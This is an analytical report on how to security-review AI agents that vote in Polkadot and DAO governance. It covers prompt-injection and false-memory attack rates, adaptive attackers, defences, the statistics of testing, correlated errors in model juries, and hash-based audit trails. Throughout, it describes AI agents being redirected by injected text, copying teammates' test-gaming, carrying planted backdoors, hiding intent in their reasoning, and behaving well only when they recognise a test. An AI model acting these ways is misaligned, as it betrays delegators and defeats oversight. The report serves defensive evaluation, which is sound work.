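They also built a set of tests that included voting in DAOs. In the tasks on DAOs and digital collectibles, ordinary injections succeeded in 5.6% of 124 cases against Claude Sonnet 3.7, but false memories succeeded in 78%. Adding security warnings to the instructions lowered the success rate of false memories to 31%. The memory tests started with the false record already in place, so they measure how readily the agent acts on false records, not how easily an outsider could plant them.

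Most of these percentages are out of date because the models were small or have since had several successors. The competition is more recent, but its results have aged too. Its attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Kurakin and colleagues, less than 1% of the competition's attacks succeed when testers replay them against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In a July 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully." Fixed collections of attacks such as AgentDojo, once the standard test, stopped distinguishing between the best models in 2025, so an operator's perfect score on one is very weak evidence of security.

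Attackers who adapt still get through. The table shows how seven models performed when Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker Kurakin and colleagues tried, ran the attacking teams.

| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted for 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted for all 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
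| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

These figures don't estimate a voting agent's flip rate, because the scenarios involved unrelated tool calls and the researchers had switched off the extra defences Google normally adds to its Gemini models. The ranking is still a concern for governance programmes that use open models, which anyone can download. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are all open, and both of Polkadot's AI delegates planned to use older open models. Programmes have a good reason to prefer open models, since outsiders can rerun the same file, but attackers can also practise on that file in private. A programme that insists on an open model should expect to rely much more on the defences around it.

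### What 300 failed attacks can prove

Suppose the testers make 300 independent attack attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt had a chance $p$ of success, the probability of seeing no success in $n$ attempts would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ for which this probability is 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 attempts, the bound is 0.99%. Even at a rate this low, an attacker who tries repeatedly can have a high chance of succeeding. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 63% over 100 attempts.

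| Attempts without a success | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 attempts, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

A single success among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

If an agent's code and instructions are public, an attacker on Polkadot can run a private copy, try 100 wordings and submit only the one that works. This requires one public proposal and deposit instead of 100. The cost of an attack therefore depends on how often the best wording works when reused. In the earlier example of a close race for 80,000 DOT, an attack on one agent was worth 5,200 DOT if it always worked. It would be worth 52 DOT at a 1% success rate, but 2,600 DOT if practice produced a wording that worked half the time.

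The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. Running one attack ten times on each of 30 proposals gives 300 runs, but if the agent tends to give the same result every time for a given proposal, the test provides little more information than 30 attempts. The cautious bound is then 9.5%. Testers can learn more from the same number of runs by using more proposals and more varied attacks, with fewer repetitions.

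The simple formula can be misleading. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within 100. The formula, which assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, would give about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. Its estimates were probably too high because some tasks resisted almost every attack while others were compromised early. The formula can also give estimates that are too low, because an attacker who learns from failures may be more likely to succeed on later attempts. It is safer to run complete attack campaigns and report the share of proposals on which an attack succeeded within one, ten and 100 attempts.

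An upper bound estimated from testing applies only to the mixture of attacks that the testers tried, so more attempts of the same kind don't extend it to other kinds of attack. Three weaker Gemini models each failed to beat Gemini 4 Argon in any of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. A reviewer who saw one of these results and treated the scenarios as a random sample could have put the share of beatable scenarios at no more than 3%. That calculation would have been correct for the weaker attacker, but a stronger one beat 13% of the same scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320.

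A model that resists prompt injection in one setting can fail in another. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A voting agent that passed its tests on proposal text alone therefore needs new tests before it starts to browse links or read chat messages.

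### Defences and what they cost

The most natural defence is to separate instructions from data. Putting markers around outside text takes almost no effort. The markers stopped the simplest attack on ElizaOS, but failed when the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer, because a similar request then looked normal. Training can strengthen the separation. Patlan and colleagues retrained a small model on examples of false memories, and the success rate of memory attacks on simple tasks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. The test used 121 prepared attacks, so it doesn't show how the model would perform against attackers who had studied the new training.

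A stricter design has one model read the proposal and fill in a form with the amount, recipient, milestones and evidence. A second model receives only the form and decides how to vote. This removes much of the attacker's wording, but it also removes details that might have mattered. An attack can still change how the first model fills in the form, and the form can still include false claims from the proposal, such as a lie about the team's record.

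Filters try to find and delete attacks. One that Gudiño and colleagues used caught 99.31% of their injected texts and flagged no genuine opinions. But combining it with short structured summaries of the opinions gave uneven results, sometimes worse than no defence. Most of the improvement came from retraining the model that wrote the consensus statement. The full set of defences also changed some verdicts when there was no attack, usually in fewer than 20% of cases, but in roughly 55% to 80% at one contested level of opinion.

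Even a small false alarm rate matters if attacks are rare. Suppose one proposal in 100 contains an attack, and a filter catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 2% of honest proposals. Among 1,000 proposals, it would flag about 10 attacks and 20 honest proposals. The programme should know this before it lets the agent reject or skip flagged proposals.

An agent that ignores links, as Cybergov did, can't be attacked through linked documents, but it misses useful detail. As a compromise, the operator could save a dated copy of each linked document for the agent to read. Everyone could then check what the agent had read, though the document could still contain an attack. Similarly, hashes of an agent's memory show that nobody has altered a record since the agent stored it, but the record may have been false from the start. A simple voting agent can do without memory between proposals, or keep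 only its own past votes, which it can read from the blockchain.

Restricting an agent's tools limits the harm a successful attack can do. If the agent can only return aye, nay or abstain, and its key can only vote, an attacker can't use it to send money. A cap on voting power limits the damage further. But neither measure makes the vote harder to change. Asking several models to vote helps less if the same text works on all of them. In the competition, the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

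In tests by Patlan and colleagues, agents completed fewer tasks when they had to ask a person to confirm each action. With no attack, GPT-4o completed all 32 tasks on DAOs and digital collectibles under ordinary instructions, but only 12 when it had to ask for confirmation first. Claude Sonnet 3.7 dropped only from 31 to 28, but false memories still misled it in 60% of cases. For a voting agent, real confirmation by a person also removes most of the autonomy that the operator is asking the programme to approve.

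Defences outside the model are still worthwhile. In a separate test with Google's extra defences switched on, attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in only 6 of 80 scenarios. The attacker was weaker and had only 25 attempts, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the defences.

An agent that abstains whenever it suspects an attack, as many operators will want, is easier to manipulate because an attacker only has to trigger the filter, not get past it. A team that expects a nay can put an obvious injection in its own proposal to make the agent abstain, which gains the team about half as much as turning the nay into an aye. A rival can make the agent abstain on a good project by planting an injection in a comment.

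An attacker might also get an agent to abstain without using an injection. Cybergov's models abstained on the mistaken referendum 1714. On Polkassembly, one model's explanation describes it as a "procedural placeholder with a 0 DOT request", and another's says there was nothing in it to act on. Abstaining was sensible because the mistake was harmless, but a tester should also try a proposal that reads like a withdrawn submission but whose on-chain instructions pay out 80,000 DOT.

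A better rule depends on who could have written the suspicious text. If it is in a comment or a lobbying message, the agent can judge the proposal without that item. If it is in the proposal itself, a nay is usually a better default than an abstention, because the proposer was responsible for the text and shouldn't gain from it. This rule will sometimes punish an honest team, such as one that asks for money to study prompt injection and quotes examples. The agent should therefore publish the passage that triggered the nay, and do so early enough for the team to ask for a human review before voting closes.

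## Testing how the agent votes

An agent can ignore every injected instruction and still vote badly. Even without an attacker, it may fund teams that write well and deliver nothing, favour applicants with familiar names, or drift away from what its operator promised. In *Cybergov V0* Karim called his system an "evaluator" of proposals, not a "discriminator", meaning it judges whether a proposal looks good and not whether the team is likely to deliver.

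Karim also instructed his models not to be agreeable, which language models tend to be. Nobody can tell from the instructions alone whether this worked. Xia and colleagues point out that engineers can formally verify a bot with fixed rules against its specification, but that current proof systems can't do the same for even a small language model with 13 billion parameters. Reviewers therefore have to watch how the agent votes.

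### Replaying past proposals

The obvious test is to give the agent old proposals and compare its votes with the results. Agostino Capponi and colleagues did this in *DAO-AI*, using 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap and Arbitrum. Software tools collected each proposal's text and votes, the mood of the forum discussion, the pattern of voting over time and the token's price movements. The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to pick the option that would do most for the DAO's long-term growth.

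The agent's choice matched the final outcome 92.5% of the time, compared with an average of 76.6% for people who had voted on at least five proposals. Much of this gap depends on how one calculates the human figure. The average across the study's four types of proposal, weighted by size, is about 88% for humans.

A high score is also easy to get when most votes are landslides. On the median proposal, the winning option had 99% of the voting power. If 90% of a DAO's proposals pass, a program that always votes yes will agree with 90% of the outcomes. Capponi and colleagues compare their agent with human voters, but not with such a program. The agent matched the outcome in 99.1% of the 2,553 yes-or-no votes they classed as "change", but in only 63.7% of the 398 they classed as "no change". Human voters show a similar drop, so the proposals may be part of the cause.

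The most important result for a security review is that the agent matched the outcome 54.2% of the time across 156 contested votes, in which the outcome had at most 60% of the voting power behind it. One delegate can swing votes like these, and the study gives little reason to trust the agent's judgement on them. But the agent's disagreement with the outcome is also weak evidence of poor judgement, because a large share of the voters disagreed with it too.

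Capponi and colleagues also looked at token prices after the decisions the agent had endorsed. On most types of proposal, the price rose about half the time, much as it did after the DAOs' actual decisions. They see this as a sign that the agent's choices made economic sense. But the agent had agreed with the DAOs on 92.5% of the proposals, so similar figures were almost inevitable.

The agent could see the running vote tally, but this wasn't the main reason for its success, because a second run without tallies or discussion still matched 91.7% of the outcomes. GPT-4o-mini may also have read about some of these votes in training, which the study doesn't check for. To test this, a reviewer can give the model only a proposal's title and ask how the vote ended. If the model does much better than chance, the replay is partly testing memory. Using proposals from after the model's release avoids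 the problem.

A perfect score for agreeing with past outcomes wouldn't show that an agent is safe. The Tornado Cash takeover proposal and Compound's proposal 289 both passed, so an agent with that score would have voted for both.

The replay set therefore needs proposals that voters got wrong. Each should be paired with a harmless version, because an agent that votes nay on everything will reject every attack. For Tornado Cash, the harmless version would be the same proposal without the function that let the attacker replace the code later. For Compound, it might be the same investment with the money under the DAO's control. The testers should change the names and amounts, since the famous cases are probably in any recent model's training data. They should also count abstentions separately from nays, since an abstention still helps the attacker.

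Such a set will be small. Even if the agent votes aye on none of 20 independent attacks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 14%.

### Changes that should not matter

Karim planned to run his models at or near a temperature of zero, which makes their output more repeatable. An agent that gives the same answer to the same text may still change its vote when someone rewrites the text. Testers can reorder the milestones, state the budget in dollars instead of DOT, or have a translator put the proposal into Spanish and back. They then measure the vote-flip rate, as in the injection tests, and compare it with the rate for repeated runs of the original. Someone who hasn't seen the votes should confirm that each rewrite kept the substance, since a shorter version may omit evidence.

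The order of the voting options in the agent's instructions deserves its own test. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models choose the better of two answers. All nine tended to favour the answer listed first, although their instructions warned them against this bias.

A test that swaps the applicant's name is harder to design, because a team's record is legitimate evidence. Karim planned to include information about the proposer in the brief that his models read. The testers should keep the record in the brief the same and change only the name, using a well-known team, an invented one, the agent's operator and one of the operator's rivals. If the agent then cites achievements that aren't in the brief, it is relying on unchecked information from its training.

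Suppose the well-known name changes six of 60 votes. If all six changes favour the team, random flipping would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time. If five favour the team and one goes against it, random flipping would produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time, so the testers need more proposals before they conclude that the agent favours the team.

### Comparing the description with the code

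A proposal's description can misrepresent the code that will run, as happened at Tornado Cash. *AI-Driven Governance & Security for ICP* presents a working prototype for another network, the Internet Computer, in which an AI audits governance proposals and gives the file and line of each finding. An agent under review should also give the file and line of each mismatch it reports, so that a person can check it in a minute or two.

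For the test, reviewers can take 30 honest proposals, leave the descriptions alone and tamper with the on-chain instructions, for example by changing the recipient, adding a second payment or multiplying the amount by ten. Polkadot records amounts in ten-billionths of a DOT, so a payment of 80,000 DOT appears as an 8 followed by 14 zeros, and a model could easily miscount the zeros. An ordinary program should compare the amounts and recipients. The model is more useful for mismatches that a program can't recognise, such as a "routine upgrade" whose code gives one account new powers. The test set should also include harmless differences, such as a total that has changed with the exchange rate, to show how often the agent raises a false alarm.

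### Votes on the agent's own money

An agent may also treat its operator's interests differently from everyone else's, whether or not anyone intended it to. A real request is a good template for testing this. *CLARYS.AI Beta Product Development* asked the Polkadot treasury for about 129,000 USDC, a dollar-backed token, to develop an AI tool for governance. Subsquare's page showed 99.6% of the weighted votes against it while voting was still open. PolkaWorld, a Polkadot community group, voted nay because it doubted that people would use the tool and that the treasury should fund general-purpose AI tools at that point.

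The testers would write several versions of this request. In one, the money goes to the agent's operator. In others, it goes to a rival agent's operator, or to a company whose link to the agent's own operator appears only in the brief's supporting facts. In a control version, the same sum goes to a governance tool that uses no AI. An aye vote for Clarys would not show bias by itself, but an agent that approves its own operator's version and rejects the control appears to favour its operator. The programme's recusal rules may require an abstention in such cases, and these tests would show whether the agent notices that the rule applies.

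Some interests don't involve a payment, so the set should include proposals to end the delegation programme, to ban AI voters, and to require delegates to use a model from a particular company.

### Does the agent follow its mandate?

Delegators choose an agent partly for its stated principles, so testers should turn each principle into a prediction about its votes. Internoun promised that GoverNoun would base its decisions on evidence and that verifiable data should support arguments. If GoverNoun follows this principle, it should support a proposal less when testers remove all the verifiable data but keep the claims. If its votes stay the same across 40 pairs of original and edited proposals, the principle does not affect how it votes.

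Reviewers should test Cybergov with proposals on which its three directives conflict. For example, the model directed to promote Polkadot's long-term growth might vote for an expensive sponsorship with a huge audience, while the one directed to protect the treasury might vote against it. People who know the directives but haven't seen the agent's votes should write down the expected answers beforehand, because otherwise almost any vote can look consistent with some reading of the mandate.

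Cybergov's published reasons help here because they list each model's vote. On *Exploring Protocol Revenue to Strengthen Polkadot's Treasury*, a proposal on the Paseo test network, all three models abstained. The growth model's reason, a lack of detail, could have come from any of the three. The models had also agreed on the mistaken referendum 1714 and on the forest on the moon. These were easy cases, but anyone could count how often the directives affected the votes across the agent's whole record.

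### What three models are worth

Karim's jury argument, which gives a majority of three 78.4% accuracy when each model is right 70% of the time, assumes independent errors. The same formula applies to an attack. If an attacker has a 10% chance of capturing each model, independently, the chance of capturing at least two is

$$3(0.1)^2 - 2(0.1)^3 = 0.028,$$

or 2.8%. If the three models always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single model.

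Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured where real models fall between these extremes. They collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models on factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. They describe each model's judgement of a case with a score,

$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i,$$

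where $W$ is a random component that all the models share, such as the effect of a misleading passage, and $\varepsilon_i$ is specific to model $i$. The model approves if its score is below a cutoff, which depends on how often it approves cases of that kind. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they always err together. Between open models from different families, Li and Hai found an average of about 0.6. When they asked one model the same question repeatedly, the correlation was close to 1, so an operator gains almost nothing by running a single model three times.

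The table applies their formula to Cybergov's rule that two of three models must agree. The last two columns show the result for an unlimited number of models, because Karim wrote that he could easily add more.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Three models: majority right | Three models: majority captured | Unlimited models: majority right | Unlimited models: majority captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 2.8% | 100% | 0% |
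| 0.6 | 72.4% | 7.3% | 75.1% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 70% | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the two extra models raise accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points. They help somewhat more against capture, but an attacker still succeeds more than twice as often as the calculation assuming independence predicts.

A stricter rule may help more than extra models. Li and Hai prove that the best threshold never falls, and may rise, as wrong approvals become more harmful. If Cybergov voted aye only when all three models supported it, the chance of capture at a correlation of 0.6 would fall from 7.3% to 2.2%, but it would support only about 50% of good proposals instead of 72%. If good and bad proposals are equally common, the stricter rule is worthwhile when backing a bad one does at least 4.4 times as much harm as failing to back a good one. Someone who assumed that the models' errors were independent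 would calculate a break-even ratio of about 16 and might wrongly keep the majority rule.

### How alike are the models' errors?

Other studies mostly point the same way. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using material that 100 people had labelled. The usual formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of $k$ members is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

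where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two members' errors. It was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, three models would be worth about 1.7. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A unanimous verdict from Cybergov's three models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the error rate on clearer questions would probably be lower.

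A majority vote among models may be no more accurate than the best single model. On the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. However, an operator can't always know in advance which model is best, and a majority vote limits the damage from picking a poor one.

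Upgrading the models may not fix this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors remained correlated when the researchers switched to each vendor's higher-tier model.

Choosing models from different companies also doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ. In Kohli's study, Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90 with one another. That study measured how far answers departed from a standard, not votes, which may explain the difference. Either way, a programme can't rely on a published figure for an applicant's models, so it has to run them separately on the same replay set and count how often they are wrong together.

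All these studies measured ordinary mistakes. The correlation under attack may well be higher, so reviewers should calculate it separately from the injection tests.

### Several agents in one programme

Five separate agents can make the same errors, just as three models inside one agent can. A programme that admits five agents for diversity should test them all on the same replay set and publish how often they fail on the same cases.

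Agents may also influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents were instructed not to write code to get around the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. In the team experiments, agents could also read their teammates' earlier submissions, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted them.

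Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents later shown those cheats also cheated. Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

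Voting resembles this setting in some ways. Delegates publish their votes and reasons, and a passed referendum is a visible sign of acceptance. An agent that sees another agent vote for its own operator's funding without penalty may take this as permission. But much of Vaid's effect may have arisen because the coding agents had a test they could not pass honestly, and the teammate's cheat showed them how to pass it. A voting agent has no such test and needs no special technique to vote aye. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks.

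Evidence from less controlled settings suggests that cheating can spread between agents. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library. The system automatically added every accepted proof to the library, including fraudulent ones, which agents found when looking for good technique. A voting agent that stores passed proposals as precedents has a similar weakness. However, Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strongly cheating spread in one real incident, because the agents that found the others' messages had probably already begun looking for ways to cheat.

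An agent's exposure depends on what it reads. At launch, Cybergov read only the proposal, so other delegates' votes could not reach its models. The agent in *DAO-AI* read tallies and past votes. Resetting the agent between proposals should also help. In Vaid's experiments, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%.

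Reviewers can adapt the experiment with little effort. They give the agent a conflict-of-interest case on its own, then repeat it with a record of two other agents that ignored the same conflict and had their votes counted. In a third version, they add to the record that the programme later cancelled those votes. In Vaid's experiments, adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating only from 96% to 68%, so a programme shouldn't assume that punishing one agent will deter the rest.

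Agents could also vote without seeing one another's choices. Xia and colleagues list a proposed Ethereum standard, ERC-8033, under which the agents in a council commit to their answers before revealing them. But delegates would then have to wait to see an agent's verdict, and some asked Cybergov to show its verdicts early.

### Behaviour that tests can miss

A fault that appears in one proposal out of 1,000 has only a 26% chance of showing up in 300 randomly chosen tests. A planted fault can be far rarer. Someone who trains or modifies the model could teach it to approve any payment to one particular account and to behave normally otherwise. Polkadot accounts are 256-bit numbers, so testers can't try them all. The agent's explanation may not reveal the fault, because a model's written reasoning can leave out the real cause of its answer. Vaid recounts earlier research in which models under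 strong training pressure kept cheating while writing reasoning that hid their intention.

Small differences between the test and real use can also change how an agent behaves. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Reviewers should therefore test the agent with its real instructions, word for word, including the parts that seem irrelevant.

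If a model is open, reviewers can examine its internal activity. Vaid trained a detector on this activity in Llama-3.1-8B to recognise when the model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. A reviewer could try to build a similar detector for "this proposal benefits my operator". It would detect only what the reviewer thought to look for, and it would require access to the model's files, which the makers of closed models don't release.

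Some agents may behave well because they recognise the test. Cybergov's code receives the name of the network with every proposal, so a dishonest operator could make a similar agent vote carefully on Paseo and differently on Polkadot by adding only a line or two of code. A code audit should catch that, but it wouldn't catch the same behaviour inside a model. A model might recognise a test from an old date, a famous attack, or a recipient account with no history. Testers can remove these clues, but they can't know whether they have found them all.

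The most realistic test is to have the agent vote privately on live referenda for several weeks before it has any delegated power. The agent runs on its normal servers and settings, and the model can't have learned the outcomes in training because they aren't known yet. The weakness of this test is that delegations are public, so the agent or its operator can see when it receives real voting power and change its behaviour then. The programme should therefore keep the private votes and compare them with later ones. If the agent's share of ayes rises from 30% to 45% on similar proposals in the month after admission, the programme should ask the operator why.

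## Proving that the reviewed agent is the one that votes

Polkadot counts any vote that carries a valid signature from the right account. Xia and colleagues model blockchain verification as a function that takes a transaction and a proof, and returns "accept" or "reject". The proof can be cryptographic, a signed statement from hardware, or a *null proof*, meaning no proof at all. In this model, every delegate on Polkadot votes with a null proof, because the signature shows who authorised the vote but not how they reached it. An operator could therefore rewrite an agent's instructions after it passes a review and keep voting from the same account.

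To confirm that the reviewed agent is the one voting, a governance programme has to ask for evidence that ties each vote to the reviewed version. Cybergov's public record is a good place to start, because Karim built it without being asked and was frank about its limits.

### The trail behind one vote

The record relies on *hashes*. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called its hash, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash. Cybergov uses SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone who saves a file's hash can therefore check later whether the file has changed.

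Karim's own server prepares the text, including the neutral model's notes, and a public GitHub runner then puts it to the three voting models. According to *Cybergov V0*, the rest of the trail comes about like this:

1. The runner hashes the models' inputs and outputs and lists the hashes in a *manifest*, a file that also fixes the version of the code.
2. It hashes the manifest and prints that hash in its public log.
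3. The voting task submits the vote and the manifest's hash to the blockchain together. The hash goes into a *remark*, a note that the blockchain records but doesn't act on.

If $c$ identifies the code, $x$ is the text the models read, $y_1$ to $y_3$ are their answers and $H$ is the hash function, the remark contains

$$h = H(m), \qquad m = \big(c,\ H(x),\ H(y_1),\ H(y_2),\ H(y_3)\big).$$

Changing any file would change $m$ and therefore $h$, so storing 32 bytes on the blockchain, at negligible cost, is enough to reveal a change to any of them.

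An outsider checks a vote by working backwards from the hash in the remark. They download the manifest and see whether its hash matches the ones in the remark and the log. They hash each file and compare the hashes with those in the manifest, then apply the two-out-of-three rule to the models' answers and see whether it gives the vote that Karim's account cast. Finally, they compare the code version with the one the reviewers approved. This last step connects the vote to the review, but nobody could do it for Cybergov because there was no approved version.

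For example, the files for referendum 100, from an early test on Paseo, include the text given to the models, each model's assessment, the combined result (three abstentions) and the manifest. The accompanying GitHub link leads to the list of all test runs, so a checker has to find the right one. Cybergov's comment with these links also appeared in the wrong place, on a test copy of Subsquare under *Exploring Protocol Revenue to Strengthen Polkadot’s Treasury*, a post about investing treasury money. The models' reasons concern an experimental governance tool that so far only collects data, which matches *AGI achieved on-chain*. This did no harm in a test, but anyone who relied on the page's heading would have thought the models had abstained on an investment policy. A checker should therefore go by the referendum number in the files and on the blockchain.

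The same files show that two of the models, Caspar and Melchior, had swapped some of their duties since Karim's application. In the application, Caspar was to look after the treasury and developer activity, and Melchior was to protect the network's security and resilience. In the test, Melchior wrote about developer activity and Caspar about resilience. The swap probably made no difference, because the voting rule treats all three models alike. But no hash would catch it, because the hashes were correct for the program that ran. It can be found only by comparing the test with the application.

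### Could the operator cheat unseen?

Karim said he could forge the models' inputs, but not without being seen. How far this is true depends on the kind of cheating.

Rewriting the record afterwards would fail because the hash is already on the blockchain. A vote signed by hand would also be detectable, because no run on GitHub would have produced a matching hash.

Rerunning the models until they give the desired answer is harder to rule out, even with public run numbers. When someone repeats a run, GitHub keeps the same run number and raises a separate attempt number, so a checker has to look at both. Even then, the numbers cover only the public runs. The code is public and the models are available to anyone who pays, so an operator could privately test ten versions of the notes that accompany the proposal, pick the one that gets an aye, and then do a single public run with it.

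The weakest point is the text itself. Suppose an operator adds the sentence "The team missed its last two deadlines" to the neutral model's notes. Every hash still matches, because the hashes are computed from the altered text. A reader who compares the published text with the original proposal may spot the sentence, and in this sense Karim is right that he couldn't forge an input unseen. But the notes come from his own server, which has no public log, so the reader can't tell whether he wrote the sentence or the neutral model generated it, and he could plausibly blame the model. If the team has edited its proposal in the meantime, the comparison also becomes less reliable.

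An operator could also change the agent's answers through hidden settings. GitHub jobs can read secrets that the public can't see, such as the password for a model service. If the service's web address were also secret, an operator could direct the runner to his own server, which could return whatever answers he liked. Nothing suggests that Karim did this. A reviewer would check that the address is in the public code.

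Preparing the text on the public runner would remove most of these problems for very little money. The runner would save Subsquare's raw reply, call the neutral model and hash both results, so the operator could not edit the text in private. He could still feed the agent false information by getting it into the proposal or onto Subsquare, but everyone else would see it too.

Internoun promised to put GoverNoun's entire lobbying history on the blockchain with each vote. This would have shown what people had sent to the agent, but not which program read it or what instructions that program had.

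### Who checks, and when?

Making cheating detectable deters an operator only if someone checks for it. Karim provided scripts for checking Cybergov votes, but no one outside the project seems to have published such a check.

Spot checks don't help much. If a checker examines a random fraction $f$ of the votes, the chance of missing all of $k$ forged ones is $(1-f)^k$. Checking one vote in five would catch an operator who forged ten votes about 89% of the time, but an operator who forged a single vote as a favour to a friend would get away with it 80% of the time. A computer can compare the hashes within seconds, so it makes more sense for the programme to check every vote automatically and have people compare the models' text with the original, which requires judgement.

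The check also has to happen before the referendum ends. Polkadot's voting instructions explain that a voter can replace or withdraw a vote while the referendum is ongoing. After that, the vote stands. An approved referendum takes effect automatically after a delay that Polkadot's help page calls "usually short". According to Polkadot Wiki's *Polkadot OpenGov Origins*, the proposer may choose a longer delay than the track's minimum, but a proposer who has helped to rig the vote has no reason to do so.

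If an agent votes on the 80,000 DOT request on the second day of the decision period, a checker may have weeks, or at least the four days for which the proposal must hold its majority, but if the agent votes in the final hour, the checker has at most an hour. Larger requests allow somewhat more time. Subsquare lists a seven-day confirmation period for referendum 1714, which is on the track for requests of up to a million DOT.

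Even a checker who acts quickly can't correct the vote, because only someone with the account's keys can replace it, and the operator under suspicion holds those keys. The Web3 Foundation could withdraw its delegation, which would remove the delegated voting weight from referenda that are still open, but it would need someone on call with the authority to do this.

It would help to change the order, so that the agent publishes its manifest and intended vote, waits a day and then signs. The checker would have that day to work before there was any vote to reverse, and other delegates would still see the verdict early. The delay matters little in a 28-day decision period, though the agent would need an exception for proposals that are about to pass.

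The evidence can disappear. GitHub keeps the logs of public projects for at most 90 days, and the fifth cohort ended on 15 January 2026, so the last of its logs would have expired by mid-April. The hashes stay on the blockchain, and the files stay online as long as Karim pays for the storage. But without the logs, an outsider can confirm only that these are the files Karim committed to, not that they came from GitHub's machine. The agent's analysis of referendum 1714, posted under the heading *Cybergov V0*, is still on Polkassembly, but the site is now a read-only archive, so anyone who finds a mistake in the analysis can't post a correction there. A programme should keep its own copy of the log and files for every vote.

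### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Another way to check a vote is to give the same text to the same models and see whether they vote the same way. Karim planned for this by setting the models' *temperature* to zero or close to it. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$ and picks token $i$ with probability

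$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. At a high temperature, less likely tokens have a decent chance. As $T$ approaches zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score. Algithami attributes the variation in models' answers to this sampling step, which suggests that a temperature of zero should get rid of it.

A model's scores for the same input can vary because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. In the standard format that most programs use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model's scores come from billions of such operations, and different chips do them in different orders. The order can change even on one machine, since a server usually processes requests from several customers together, and the size of the group affects how it splits up the work.

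The differences are tiny and usually have no effect, but if two tokens have almost the same score, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks first. The model then builds on that token, so the rest of the answer may differ too. This is most likely to change the vote when the model was already almost as likely to vote the other way. Operators can remove the variation by using software that always adds numbers in the same order, which is usually slower, and by running it on identical hardware.

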